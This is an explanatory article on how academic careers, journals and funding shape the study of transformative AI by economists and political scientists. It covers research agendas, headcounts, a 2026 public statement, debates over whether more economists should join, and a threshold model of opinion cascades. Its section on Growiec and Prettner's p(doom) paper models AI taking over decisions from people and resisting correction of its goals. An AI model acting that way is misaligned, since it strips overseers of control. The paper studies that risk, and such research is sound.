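# Career and funding support for economists and political scientists who study transformative AI

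## Transformative AI research and the academic career system

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence able to change the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, usually by doing most of the work that people now do. A small number of economists and political scientists study how fast output would then grow, who would earn what, and which governments and firms would hold power. Nearly all of them trained in universities and many still work there, so they depend on a system of degrees, journals, grants and probationary jobs that developed around other subjects. Whether a young scholar takes up TAI depends largely on how that system treats the work and who will pay for it.

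### What counts as transformative AI

Economists have the most exact definition of transformative AI. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times the historical average. As RAND explains, this growth is the part of the growth in output per hour that remains after economists subtract the contributions of better-skilled workers and additional equipment. Total factor productivity in the United States has grown by very roughly 1 per cent a year over the long run, a pace at which the output from a fixed set of inputs doubles in about 70 years. At 3 per cent it doubles in about 23 years, and at 5 per cent in about 14.

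The definition is based on AI's effects, so a system could outperform people at every task and still not meet it for years because regulators, factories and customers were slow to adapt. Also, nobody could tell whether a system met the definition until productivity statistics were available. Looser definitions are still in use, even at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. The lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (December 2025) went back to defining transformative AI as AI that brings change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but faster and broader.

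The productivity test leaves out too much for a political scientist. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, the founding agenda on the political side, counts as transformative any advanced AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A surveillance system that made a dictatorship permanent would qualify even if it had no effect on productivity. Dafoe deliberately set this lower threshold to include developments that look small at first, as the first steam engines did.

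Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort the open questions into nine "Grand Challenges":

1. economic growth
2. invention, discovery and innovation
3. income distribution
4. concentration of decision-making and power
5. geoeconomics, meaning the use of economic strength against other states
6. information, communication and knowledge
7. AI safety and alignment, meaning whether AI systems act as people intend
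8. meaning and well-being
9. transition dynamics, or how to get from the present economy to the new one

A typical economist's question from the list is what the main bottlenecks to growth will be. If AI makes drug design almost free but clinical trials still take years, how much faster will new drugs arrive? Dafoe asks a political scientist's question, whether AI-enabled surveillance, persuasion and robotics would make totalitarian states more capable and harder to bring down. Even dictators have needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. How much of that restraint would remain once machines do their work? The fourth and fifth challenges on the list belong to political science at least as much as to economics, although three economists drew up the list.

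### Two ways to study AI and jobs

The economics of current AI, the study of systems already in use, is separate from research on transformative AI, and the two differ most clearly in how researchers design studies. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues took more than 18,000 tasks that make up American jobs and estimated which ones GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would affect. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, reports their finding that in 19 per cent of jobs, the model would significantly affect at least half the tasks. Because the model and the jobs already existed, others can check the estimate against what workers in those jobs have since done with the software.

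Pascual Restrepo, an economist who works on automation, had no such data for his chapter in the 2025 conference volume on TAI from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit network of economists in the United States. He assumed artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can, and worked out where wages would settle in the long run. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reports his finding that wages may converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate what the worker does, and that labour's share of income approaches zero even if people keep some economic role. To see why labour's share falls, suppose a fixed amount of computing power can replicate one person's yearly work. If the stock of computing power grows a thousandfold while the population stays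 the same, human work becomes a tiny fraction of all the work done, though the wage need not fall.

No present-day dataset can settle whether Restrepo is right, though readers can check his algebra and dispute his assumptions. The two literatures also consider effects of very different sizes. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites an estimate of roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, which is typical of work on nearer-term AI. It also includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, and the only suitable comparison for that scenario came from models of growth under general AI.

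The division between research on the present and research on the future is not always clear. Manning and Aguirre, writing in the same NBER volume as Restrepo, studied today's American workforce. Agrawal and colleagues report that they counted 7.2 million workers who are both highly exposed to AI and badly placed to adapt. Their study uses current data to address a question about the future, a compromise open to scholars who want to work on TAI and still have something to measure.

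### From first research job to tenure

A career in American economics now often starts with a predoc, a research assistant job of one or two years before the PhD. Professors and central bank research departments hire predocs based on grades, mathematics courses and usually a coding test, and pay them from a grant or research budget. Predocs clean data and run regressions for someone else's project. They hope to get a letter of recommendation from a well-known economist, so their employer's interests shape their first few years. Predocs are less common in political science, where many students take a master's degree before the PhD and others go straight from a first degree. Faculty committees admit master's students based on grades and written work, and the students mostly pay for the degree themselves.

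A committee of professors decides who enters a PhD programme, based on letters, transcripts and evidence of research experience. Economists give great weight to mathematics, and political scientists to a writing sample. In the United States, the university normally waives tuition and pays a stipend for about five years, in return for some teaching or research assistance. European doctorates are shorter, and the money more often comes from a research council or a supervisor's grant. After the coursework and examinations, an adviser and a small committee judge the dissertation. An economics dissertation is usually three papers, one of which, the "job market paper", is the main work the candidate presents when applying for jobs. Political scientists write either three papers or the draft of a book.

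Candidates then enter the job market. Members of a hiring department read each candidate's paper and advisers' letters, invite a few candidates to give a talk, and vote; a dean approves the offer. Political science departments tend to advertise by subfield, such as international relations or comparative politics, so someone who works on AI has to apply primarily as a specialist in one of those subfields.

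Some scholars take a postdoc, a temporary research post of one to three years, before a permanent job. Postdocs have long been common in political science and have become more common in economics. A professor or research centre director selects candidates based on their dissertation and research plan, and pays the salary from a grant or an endowment. Hiring a postdoc seldom requires a vote of the whole department, so it is the easiest academic position for an outside funder to add.

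The tenure track is a probationary post, usually of six or seven years, that ends in a permanent job or dismissal. In the United States, the university commonly pays an assistant professor's salary for nine months of the year, and the assistant professor relies on grants or a start-up fund for the summers. Colleagues review progress about halfway through. Towards the end, the department asks senior scholars at other universities to assess the candidate's research. Its tenured members then vote on the basis of the publications, the scholars' letters and the teaching, which counts for less at research universities. A dean, a university committee and a provost can each overturn the vote. A candidate who is denied tenure generally has one more year before leaving. Probation is gentler at British universities, where new lecturers serve a few years and most then stay.

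### Papers, journals and grant money

Since journals can take years to publish an economics article, economists first read each other's research as working papers, which circulate before peer review. The NBER's series is the best known, and it only includes papers with at least one author whom the NBER has appointed as an affiliate. NBER publications may analyse policies but may not recommend any, which matters for a subject so close to policy. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this rule when they present the policy chapters of their book. Political scientists also circulate drafts, but no single series in their field confers comparable standing.

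In hiring and tenure decisions, economists give the most weight to publications in five journals, known as the "top five": *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. The nearest equivalents in political science are the *American Political Science Review*, the *American Journal of Political Science* and the *Journal of Politics*, along with leading subfield journals such as *International Organization* and *World Politics*. A book from a good university press can also be the main basis for a political scientist's tenure case, but rarely for an economist's. When a paper is submitted to a journal, the editor may reject it without sending it to referees (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise, two or more anonymous specialists review it, and the editor then rejects it or asks for revisions.

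Grants reach scholars through the university, which keeps part of the money as overhead, or indirect costs, to cover buildings, administration and other general expenses. If a project needs $100,000 and the university adds 50 per cent, the funder pays $150,000, a third of which is overhead. Scholars also use grants for teaching buyouts, in which the grant pays the university to release a professor from a course. A department that prices one course at an eighth of a year's salary would charge $18,750 for someone who earns $150,000, and would use the money to hire a substitute. For a theorist who needs no laboratory and little data, the extra research time may be the most useful thing a grant can provide.

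### How the field began

In economics, the study of AI started at the centre of the profession. The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists almost entirely senior professors, including Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Milgrom, and a dinner panel with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the conference book edited by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), deals mostly with machine learning as a new general-purpose technology, similar to electricity or the internet. The publisher's description of the book calls artificial general intelligence "still-hypothetical".

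The book did cover TAI, in the chapter on growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They discussed "singularities" and superintelligence, and used William Baumol's old idea of cost disease to argue that growth is limited by what is essential but hard to improve. If machines make everything cheap except haircuts, for example, people spend a rising share of their income on haircuts, and growth in the whole economy drifts towards the rate at which hairdressers become more productive. Work on bottlenecks under TAI still starts from this argument.

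The NBER followed up in September 2018 with a one-day workshop for young scholars, funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The program included a session on AI and growth by Benjamin Jones (NBER 2018). The main conference became a regular event, but its papers tended to focus on AI as it existed at the time. NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a paper on whether pricing algorithms learn to collude, and the meeting covered in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opened with a paper on digital advertising.

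Political scientists began further from their discipline's main institutions. Allan Dafoe had been an assistant professor of political science at Yale, according to his speaker introduction in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*. In 2018, by then at Oxford, he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which describes itself as originally part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute and an independent non-profit since 2021. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said there were "almost a dozen of us" at the centre. GovAI (2018) thanks several funders, among them the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and the Open Philanthropy Project.

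Dafoe wrote most of the centre's research agenda himself, with help from many colleagues. His first draft dates from July 2017, two months before the Toronto conference. The August 2018 version has three parts: the technical landscape, or what AI may become able to do and when; AI politics, from domestic repression to arms races; and ideal governance, or the institutions people would build if they could agree. Dafoe called scholarly attention to the subject negligible. He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized extreme risks, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways money and effort can do the most good. He also warned that a newcomer might need several months to get up to speed, a real drawback for anyone who has six years to earn tenure.

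By 2024, forecasts had moved enough to bring economists back to the larger question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in their draft white paper that the median date for a general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved from 2062 to 2032 in about four years. The paper grew partly out of a March 2024 workshop on the economics of TAI at Asilomar, California, whose participants they thank for suggestions. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab funded the work. Korinek listed GovAI as one of his affiliations, so by then at least one researcher belonged to both the Oxford and NBER lines of research.

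The draft had sixteen questions under eight headings, and the transition to a TAI economy ran through all of them. The 2025 version has twenty-one questions and makes the transition a separate challenge, the ninth. himaginary (2025) reproduces the full list in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*, a post on a Japanese economics blog. Brynjolfsson and colleagues issued the agenda as an NBER working paper and published it in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. All three are established professors who could publish there with little risk to their careers, but an assistant professor of economics would have had to consider how much it would count toward tenure.

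## How many scholars study transformative AI, and why others do not

Nobody keeps a register of the scholars who study TAI. Published figures for economists range from fewer than a dozen to nearly 2,000, because some people counted researchers and others counted signatures. Neither count measures how many scholars could referee a paper on TAI or supervise a student who wanted to write one.

### Economists

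The lowest estimate is from April 2026, when a contributor to an online forum guessed that probably fewer than a dozen economists took transformative AI seriously at all. The contributor had spent some months reading the economics of AI and writing to economists. One person replied that the guess was too low by orders of magnitude. Another agreed that it was too low but thought the subject was still a niche. The contributor had discussed the work of ten researchers, not all of them economists, so the guess is roughly the number of researchers an outsider finds after some months of reading.

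The NBER's conference on TAI, held at Stanford in September 2025, gives a higher count. Agrawal and colleagues' introduction to the conference volume names 28 authors across sixteen studies and omits some co-authors of two of them. If writing one chapter is enough to qualify, a dozen is plainly too low. But the chapters were assigned, and Brynjolfsson opened the conference by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a country of geniuses in a data center: millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in nearly every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. An economist could write a chapter on that assumption while doubting it, and then return to other work.

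Some authors also stayed close to the present. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote on his own website after the September workshops that about half of the NBER papers dealt with existing capabilities. The editors' summaries allow a rough check:

- Seven chapters make little sense without far stronger AI. Restrepo's on wages is one. In another, Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could raise revenue once there is little labour income to tax, and end with a tax on autonomous AI systems.
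- Five would keep most of their point if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Coyle and Poquiz, for instance, explain how GDP misses free digital goods, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that people will produce less original information if AI passes it on too well.
- Four, on market power, the organisation of firms and AI agents that trade with each other, could go either way.

Cunningham's "about half" is therefore fair if the last four count as studies of existing AI, and too high if they do not.

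A count of papers would be better evidence of sustained work, but the subject codes that economists attach to their papers do not separate TAI from other new technology. The research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal has one code for technological change and another for the role of economists. One citation index lists only three works that cite it. Korinek co-wrote one, and the other two are about the economics of current AI, using American job advertisements and Belgian start-ups. Such indexes are slow and miss many citations. By contrast, the syllabus of a course on the economics of TAI, from the Stanford lab of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, has at least twenty topics. The later topics draw on philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Hilary Greaves as well as economists, and one reading is an unfinished paper.

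The largest figures come from "We Must Act Now", a public statement that Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham released on 13 July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later the total was approaching 2,000 (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The four-sentence statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that the economic change could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. It adds that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and to steer AI so that it "complements humans and benefits society".

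Many of the signatories do no research on TAI, and some are not economists. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) mentions computer scientists and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Poets&Quants' *Dozens of B-School Profs Warn We Must Act Now* (2026) counts 40 business school professors among the first 200 or so signatories. Axios also lists the historian Niall Ferguson and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and attributes the broad support to short, vague wording.

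A signature is also a poor guide to interest in the subject. Noah Smith and Daron Acemoglu both write about AI constantly, but they ended up on opposite sides because of a sentence about steering. Smith, an economics writer who publishes as Noahpinion, explained his refusal in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He accepted that AI might matter a great deal, but he expected the organisers to publish policy proposals later and did not want to be linked with ideas he had not seen. Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has long been the best-known sceptic of large productivity gains from AI, signed only after helping to revise the text.

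The statement does show how respectable the topic has become. Acemoglu's co-author Simon Johnson, who had also played down the threat to jobs, signed too, and Brynjolfsson spoke of "a notable change in the profession" (quoted in The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*). Together, these figures suggest that several dozen economists have written at least one substantial piece about AI far stronger than today's, and that hundreds will publicly call for such work. The number who work on it year after year is probably closer to the forum guess than to the signature count. Some of that group work outside universities. Korinek was on leave to head a team at Anthropic when the statement came out (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*), and Cunningham was a researcher at METR.

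### Political scientists

Political science has an official headcount, but it covers work on AI in general, not just transformative AI. It comes from the Presidential Task Force on AI, Politics, and Political Science, which the American Political Science Association (APSA, 2026) created in autumn 2025 under Taeku Lee, Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker. The members released draft chapters in May 2026, and Cambridge University Press is due to publish the book in January 2027. The publisher lists over 60 contributors, Persily and Tucker (2026) put the number close to 60, across twelve chapters, in *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, and Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* gives more than 50. The contributors include people from other fields, such as Persily, a law professor, and Linda Eggert, who teaches philosophy and worked on the political theory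 chapter.

The topics include campaigns, election administration, online information, public opinion, national security, policymaking, political theory, economic inequality, race and gender, research methods, and teaching. The last two concern how political scientists do their own jobs. *Teaching and Learning Political Science in the Era of AI*, for example, covers cheating, the redesign of assignments, and the unreliability of software for detecting AI-written essays.

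Judging by their abstracts, the drafts have very little to do with AI much stronger than today's. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026) treats AI as a general-purpose technology and argues that rivalry between states depends increasingly on chips, data centres and the ability of armies and firms to absorb new tools. It also argues that governments are turning from arms-control treaties to export controls and voluntary standards, because nobody can easily verify how capable another country's AI is. This difficulty would matter even more if one state were close to human-level AI, but the abstract does not mention that possibility.

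*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares forecasts of which occupations AI threatens and finds that they differ widely, which it suggests may explain why public opinion is unsettled. It also links the cost of training AI to the concentration of capital, and that concentration to the technology industry's interest in capturing its regulators. A political scientist interested in TAI would want to go further and ask what happens to democracy if governments no longer need most people's work or taxes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, Flanigan, Foos and colleagues keep even more closely to present tools when they discuss elections. They report that election officials confine AI to back-office tasks because it tends to make things up, a limit that better systems could remove within a few years.

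*AI and Political Theory* (2026) goes furthest, considering whether AI systems could have rights and which basic assumptions of political theory might need rethinking. The report's *Introduction* (2026) also promises an epilogue on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. None of these abstracts mentions AI that matches people at most work.

The editors had reasons for this, since APSA asked for a foundation for empirical study and nobody can yet observe politics under TAI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, Persily (2026) presents the volume as a snapshot of the summer of 2026 and notes that many people consider AI overhyped, at least in the short term. Some of the volume's themes, above all the power of a few AI companies, would also apply in a world with TAI. Still, its 60 contributors study current AI, and there is no comparable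 count of scholars who study TAI. Those who do tend to work outside the task force. The Stanford syllabus cites Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe under AI governance. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, calls the design of "political superintelligence" the political science question of our time. He uses the term for tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions, not for a machine that governs.

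### Whether more economists should take it up

Joel Becker makes the most insistent case for recruiting economists in *Economists, mobilize*. Becker, a former predoc, starts from an argument by Cunningham, his colleague at METR, that there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will exceed people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Because this would be an unprecedented shock, the argument goes, economists should treat it as urgently as they would a world war or COVID. People can accept this without thinking TAI is likely, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

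Becker also argues that a capable newcomer could reach the frontier quickly, because few people work on the subject and METR is too stretched to answer some of the most basic questions. He ranks three questions above all others: when AI will sharply speed up research on AI itself, how soon after that something like superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do about both. He dismisses applied studies of "yesterday's AI" as a distraction, but he also recommends randomised trials of AI on real technical work and repeated surveys of how much it raises technical workers' output, both of which would collect data on systems already in use. His real complaint is with studies from which nobody will learn anything about the next system, and many economists who work on current AI could meet it by studying different workers.

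The best-argued opposition comes from John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, interviewed for the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*. Cochrane expects AI to be one of the defining technologies of the age, but he says that many papers on what it might do are already coming out. He argues that economists who want more should apply their usual test and identify the market failure that holds the research back. He suspects that the call to "understand" AI is mainly a request for subsidy.

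The standard reply is that markets supply too little of this research, because everybody would benefit from knowing how to tax an economy without wages, while the scholar who works it out spends the time and takes the career risk alone. Cochrane half concedes this when he says that governments have done well at funding some basic research. The volume of papers he points to is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them concern AI as it is now. But he is right that somebody has to show there is a shortage. Advocates have mostly asserted it, and they tend to work at organisations that would gain if funders agreed.

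Cochrane's second objection is that economists are bad at studying completely new technologies. He cites estimates of the cost of climate change a century ahead, which he considers extraordinarily poor work. A commenter on the April forum post doubted that there was much to say at all. The commenter argued that nothing is scarce if AI kills everyone, that the economy carries on much as before if TAI never arrives, and that if thinking becomes almost free, the world is so different that any model is a guess.

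Economists have more to study in the third case than the commenter supposed. Benjamin Jones argues in the NBER volume that even with unlimited machine intelligence, running experiments, getting regulatory approval and changing human habits would still take time, so scarcity would shift elsewhere. Economists can work out where. Chad Jones's chapter in the same volume is a better test of the objection because he estimates how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity. He uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their chance of dying. Agrawal and colleagues report his answer as probably more than 1 per cent of GDP a year, with baseline estimates around 16 per cent.

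A simplified version shows where such numbers come from. If people value a life at $10 million, and spending on AI safety would cut everyone's chance of dying by one in a thousand, the spending is worth $10,000 a person, which is more than a tenth of yearly output per head in the United States. If it cut the chance by only one in ten thousand, it would be worth $1,000, or about 1 per cent. The answer is proportional to both the value of a life and the reduction in risk, but economists have good evidence on the first and none on the second. Cochrane is therefore right that economic data will not supply the size of the reduction, but wrong that economists can contribute nothing here, since readers can see from Jones's method that this is the fact they most need.

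Explicit forecasts can impose some discipline before data arrive, because readers can score them later. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), written after an AI conference called the Curve, puts forecasts of economic impact first among five kinds of work that people there kept asking for. Cunningham felt bad about scolding others for not doing the work, and added tentative guesses of his own.

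A third objection is that there is plenty to do in the present. Cochrane would deal with AI's effects as they appear, and he notes that AI had not yet changed the productivity or employment statistics. Noahpinion reports that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same in July 2026 as before ChatGPT, and that in one study companies that adopted AI hired more than others in their industry. He does want action on AI's threat to security, which he considers severe. Among political scientists, the task force's concerns about biased systems and opaque outputs reflect a similar focus on the present, though its politics are very different.

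Whether the statistics show as little disruption as Cochrane thinks depends on how one breaks them down. In *'We are driving in the fog'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year, according to payroll data on 4.6 million workers that Brynjolfsson tracks with the company ADP. Which occupations count as exposed is disputed. Lichtenberg also describes a comparison of five measures of exposure by Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Some are based on what workers do with AI and others on what AI could do in theory. The measures differ most on telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, which are the jobs that people most want to flag.

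Better data will settle some of this, but the argument for waiting depends on how fast AI changes the economy. If the change takes forty years, economists can follow the evidence as they did with computers. If it takes five, a study that begins when the damage shows up in the statistics could be published after the important decisions are made. Korinek makes this argument in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, where he says that waiting for certainty means arriving too late. His argument supports paying a few people to prepare, but it does not obviously support redirecting a whole profession, which is what the comparison with a world war implies.

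Finally, economics may be the wrong discipline. Some people who expect TAI soon consider the new field overrated because they think economists have a poor record on advanced AI and drift towards reassuring conclusions. They would rather fund projects in which economics is one view among several. Some support for this comes from within the profession. In a reply to *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a professor of economics wrote that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people use. The professor blames the habit of dividing production between labour, which people do, and capital, which they use. A machine that can run a company fits neither category. The professor's own models instead divide production into physical work and information processing, either of which can be done by people or machines.

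A survey of economists and AI experts complicates this complaint. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities asked both groups what AI would do to the American economy. They then used variance decomposition to split the differences between people's forecasts into the parts that come from each underlying belief. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, disagreement about the long run came less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve than from beliefs about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, which were the main source, so two economists can agree on the chance of rapid progress by 2030 and still expect very different growth.

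That result is awkward for both camps. Becker spends much of his essay on evidence that AI is improving quickly, but an economist could accept all of it without changing their mind. The dispute is about how capability turns into output and wages. That is an economic question, so if economists have a bad record on it, the remedy is at least partly better economics.

### Reputation and the threshold model

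Some economists may also stay away from TAI because they fear colleagues will take them for cranks. Becker, a METR researcher, says he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately accept Cunningham's argument. He wants them to speak up and start a "preference cascade", in which others who privately agree do the same, and he thinks the benefits outweigh the harm to their reputations. His evidence is hearsay, and the people who admit such views to him are not a random sample. But it is well understood that when people hide their views, a field can stay small even if most people in it would like it to grow.

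The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the basic model in 1978 to explain riots, strikes and similar events. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before they will join. Timur Kuran, an economist, later applied the idea to revolutions. People hide their opinions when voicing them is risky, which Kuran calls preference falsification, so nobody knows how much support a cause has until that support suddenly becomes visible.

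Suppose 100 scholars privately think that TAI deserves serious research. Each will say so publicly once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one scholar at each. The scholar with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the scholar with a threshold of 1, then the scholar with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

A second group is the same except that the scholar whose threshold was 1 now needs to see two colleagues speak first. The scholar with a threshold of 0 still speaks, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. In general, the process stops at the smallest number of speakers that equals the number of scholars with thresholds at or below it. That number is 100 in the first group and 1 in the second, although the average threshold differs only slightly, at 49.5 and 49.51. A survey of private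 opinion would find no difference between the groups, but a visitor to their conferences would conclude that the first was full of enthusiasts and the second had only one.

The model implies that the same grant can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the gap between the number of scholars already speaking and the next threshold. In the group above, a fellowship that persuades any one of the 99 silent scholars to speak makes two speakers, which is enough for the scholars with a threshold of 2 to join, and then all the rest follow. But if everyone whose threshold lay between 1 and 9 had a threshold of 10 instead, one fellowship would add only one speaker, and the funder would have to pay for nine before anyone else joined. Funders cannot observe thresholds, so they cannot know beforehand how many grants it will take and may stop one grant too early.

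Letting people move together can also help. Suppose an organiser collects signatures in confidence and promises to publish them only if 50 people sign. The stalled group has exactly 50 people with a threshold of 49 or less, and all of them can sign safely. Once the organiser publishes their names, the scholar with a threshold of 50 joins, and the remaining 49 follow. A research centre that hires five people in one year protects them in the same way on a smaller scale.

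The July statement is weak evidence of a cascade, even though it went from 200 names to nearly 2,000 in two days. The organisers opened the list to anyone just as newspapers covered it, and the total would have grown in much the same way if most people had simply not heard of it before. The best-documented individual decisions do not fit a cascade well either. Acemoglu's signature depended on the wording, not on how many others had signed. Smith worried about his reputation, but he feared joining a crowd whose later demands he could not control, so more signatures would not have reassured him.

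The model also leaves out who is speaking. A nervous assistant professor may give more weight to one signature from Acemoglu than to fifty from strangers, and more still to the views of the three senior colleagues who will vote on tenure. It also omits people who are silent because they disagree. The survey suggests that there are many of them, and the number of people speaking should not sway them. If it does, Kuran's problem occurs in reverse, because doubters keep quiet once the topic becomes fashionable and the field loses critics it needs.

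Above all, doing research on TAI is much harder than speaking about it. Signing a statement takes a minute, while a paper takes a year or more of the six or seven that an assistant professor has before the tenure decision. Even scholars who no longer mind what their colleagues think need a journal to accept their work, and the economist Jakub Growiec, who has written openly about TAI for years, has repeatedly had papers rejected.

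## How journals and tenure decisions treat work on future AI

Growiec, a growth theorist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, wrote one of those papers with Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Journals rejected it at least eight times, seven of them without sending it to a referee. Growiec could keep trying because he was already a professor. A younger scholar has to persuade the same editors and referees before a tenure committee reviews their publications, and work on future AI can fail at any of those stages.

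### Growiec and Prettner's paper

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. The term p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. They build it from four others: that TAI arrives (p1), that it takes over the main decisions from people (p2), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p3), and that, if its goals are good at first, it resists correction when they later go wrong (p4). Two paths then lead to disaster:

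p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If every probability is one half, the first path contributes 12.5 per cent and the second 6.25 per cent, for a total of about 19 per cent. If p1 is 0.2 and the others are 0.1, the total is 0.38 per cent. Growiec and Prettner chose such values to match well-known people's estimates and warn that the values are only illustrations. Their main result is that the planner should pay a great deal to reduce the risk even when it is small.

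By Growiec's account, audiences at conferences and seminars liked the paper and raised no serious objections. But *Futures*, a journal devoted to the study of possible futures, replied that the topic was outside its scope, though the results were of potential interest. When a journal eventually sent the paper to referees, one complained that the probabilities were highly subjective and had no empirical support. The other, in a review of four short sentences, also found too few facts. The referees also objected that the paper defined alignment and corrigibility (whether an AI system lets its goals be corrected) without giving a practical way to achieve either, and that it was "overly absolute" to assume that nobody could reverse an AI takeover. The editor rejected the paper.

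Growiec blames journals' preference for empirical studies, because AI changes so quickly that the data always describe systems people have stopped using. He also suspects that the topic of extinction frightens editors, and that they may think a journal gains nothing from predicting it correctly, since nobody would be left to cite the paper. In online comments, he adds that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

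Growiec lists the paper as an open-access article in volume 163 of *Economic Modelling* (2026), published a little over a year after he and Prettner first circulated it. This is an ordinary economics journal. Its recent articles on RePEc, an online index of economics research, are mostly empirical and include a study of green finance and bird diversity in China. So at least one mainstream editor was willing to publish a theoretical paper about extinction. In their April 2025 abstract, Growiec and Prettner called the world's efforts on AI safety "vastly insufficient", but a year later they had softened this to "insufficient".

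### Which objections were fair

The complaint about probabilities was half right. Growiec answers that nobody can measure how often AI wipes out humanity, and that the argument does not need a particular figure because even a very small risk justifies more spending. That supports spending more but does not establish how much more. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect run from under 0.01 per cent to over 95 per cent, and the amount a planner should pay to remove a small risk is roughly proportional to its size. The amount also depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk, as it does in Chad Jones's estimate of what to spend on AI safety, and a referee who asked for facts on that would have had a strong case.

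The demand for a practical route to alignment was unfair. The model defines alignment precisely, as the AI maximising the same measure of human welfare as a benevolent human planner would. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system, but economists can still study its effects, just as they can study how a cure for cancer would affect pensions without knowing how to cure cancer.

The strongest of the three objections was that the formula treats an AI takeover as irreversible. If people regained control half the time, the 19 per cent would fall to about 9. Growiec answered the objection with a joke about film heroes, but he and Prettner do argue that AI's abilities would grow so much faster than human thinking that people could never catch up. A referee could reasonably ask them to vary that assumption. Their main result holds even for small risks, so the objection justified requesting a revision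 rather than rejecting the paper.

Eight rejections in a row would not be unusual even if journals chose papers at random. If each accepted 6 per cent of submissions, 61 per cent of papers would be rejected eight times running. Seven desk rejections are harder to attribute to chance, because if editors turned away half of all papers without review, only one in 128 would be desk-rejected seven times. But these calculations treat the decisions as independent, and they were not. The editors were all judging the same paper, and whatever put off the first, whether the subject, the method or a poor fit with the journal, probably put off the others too.

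### Tenure and the top five

An article in *Economic Modelling* would do very little for an assistant professor's tenure case at a leading American department. Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, followed economists hired by the top 35 American departments between 1996 and 2010. After controlling for the number of publications, citations and several other factors, they estimated that the chance of getting tenure in the first job was 29 per cent with one article in a top-five journal, 43 with two and 63 with three or more. Without a top-five article, the highest chance was 24 per cent, for economists with two articles in the leading journals of a specialist field.

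Heckman and Moktan sorted economists with at least three articles into four groups by how often others had cited their work. Economists in the most-cited group with no article in a top-five journal were no more likely to get tenure than those in the least-cited group with one. A single top-five article was associated with a 22 per cent chance of tenure in the top ten departments and a 39 per cent chance in those ranked 21 to 35.

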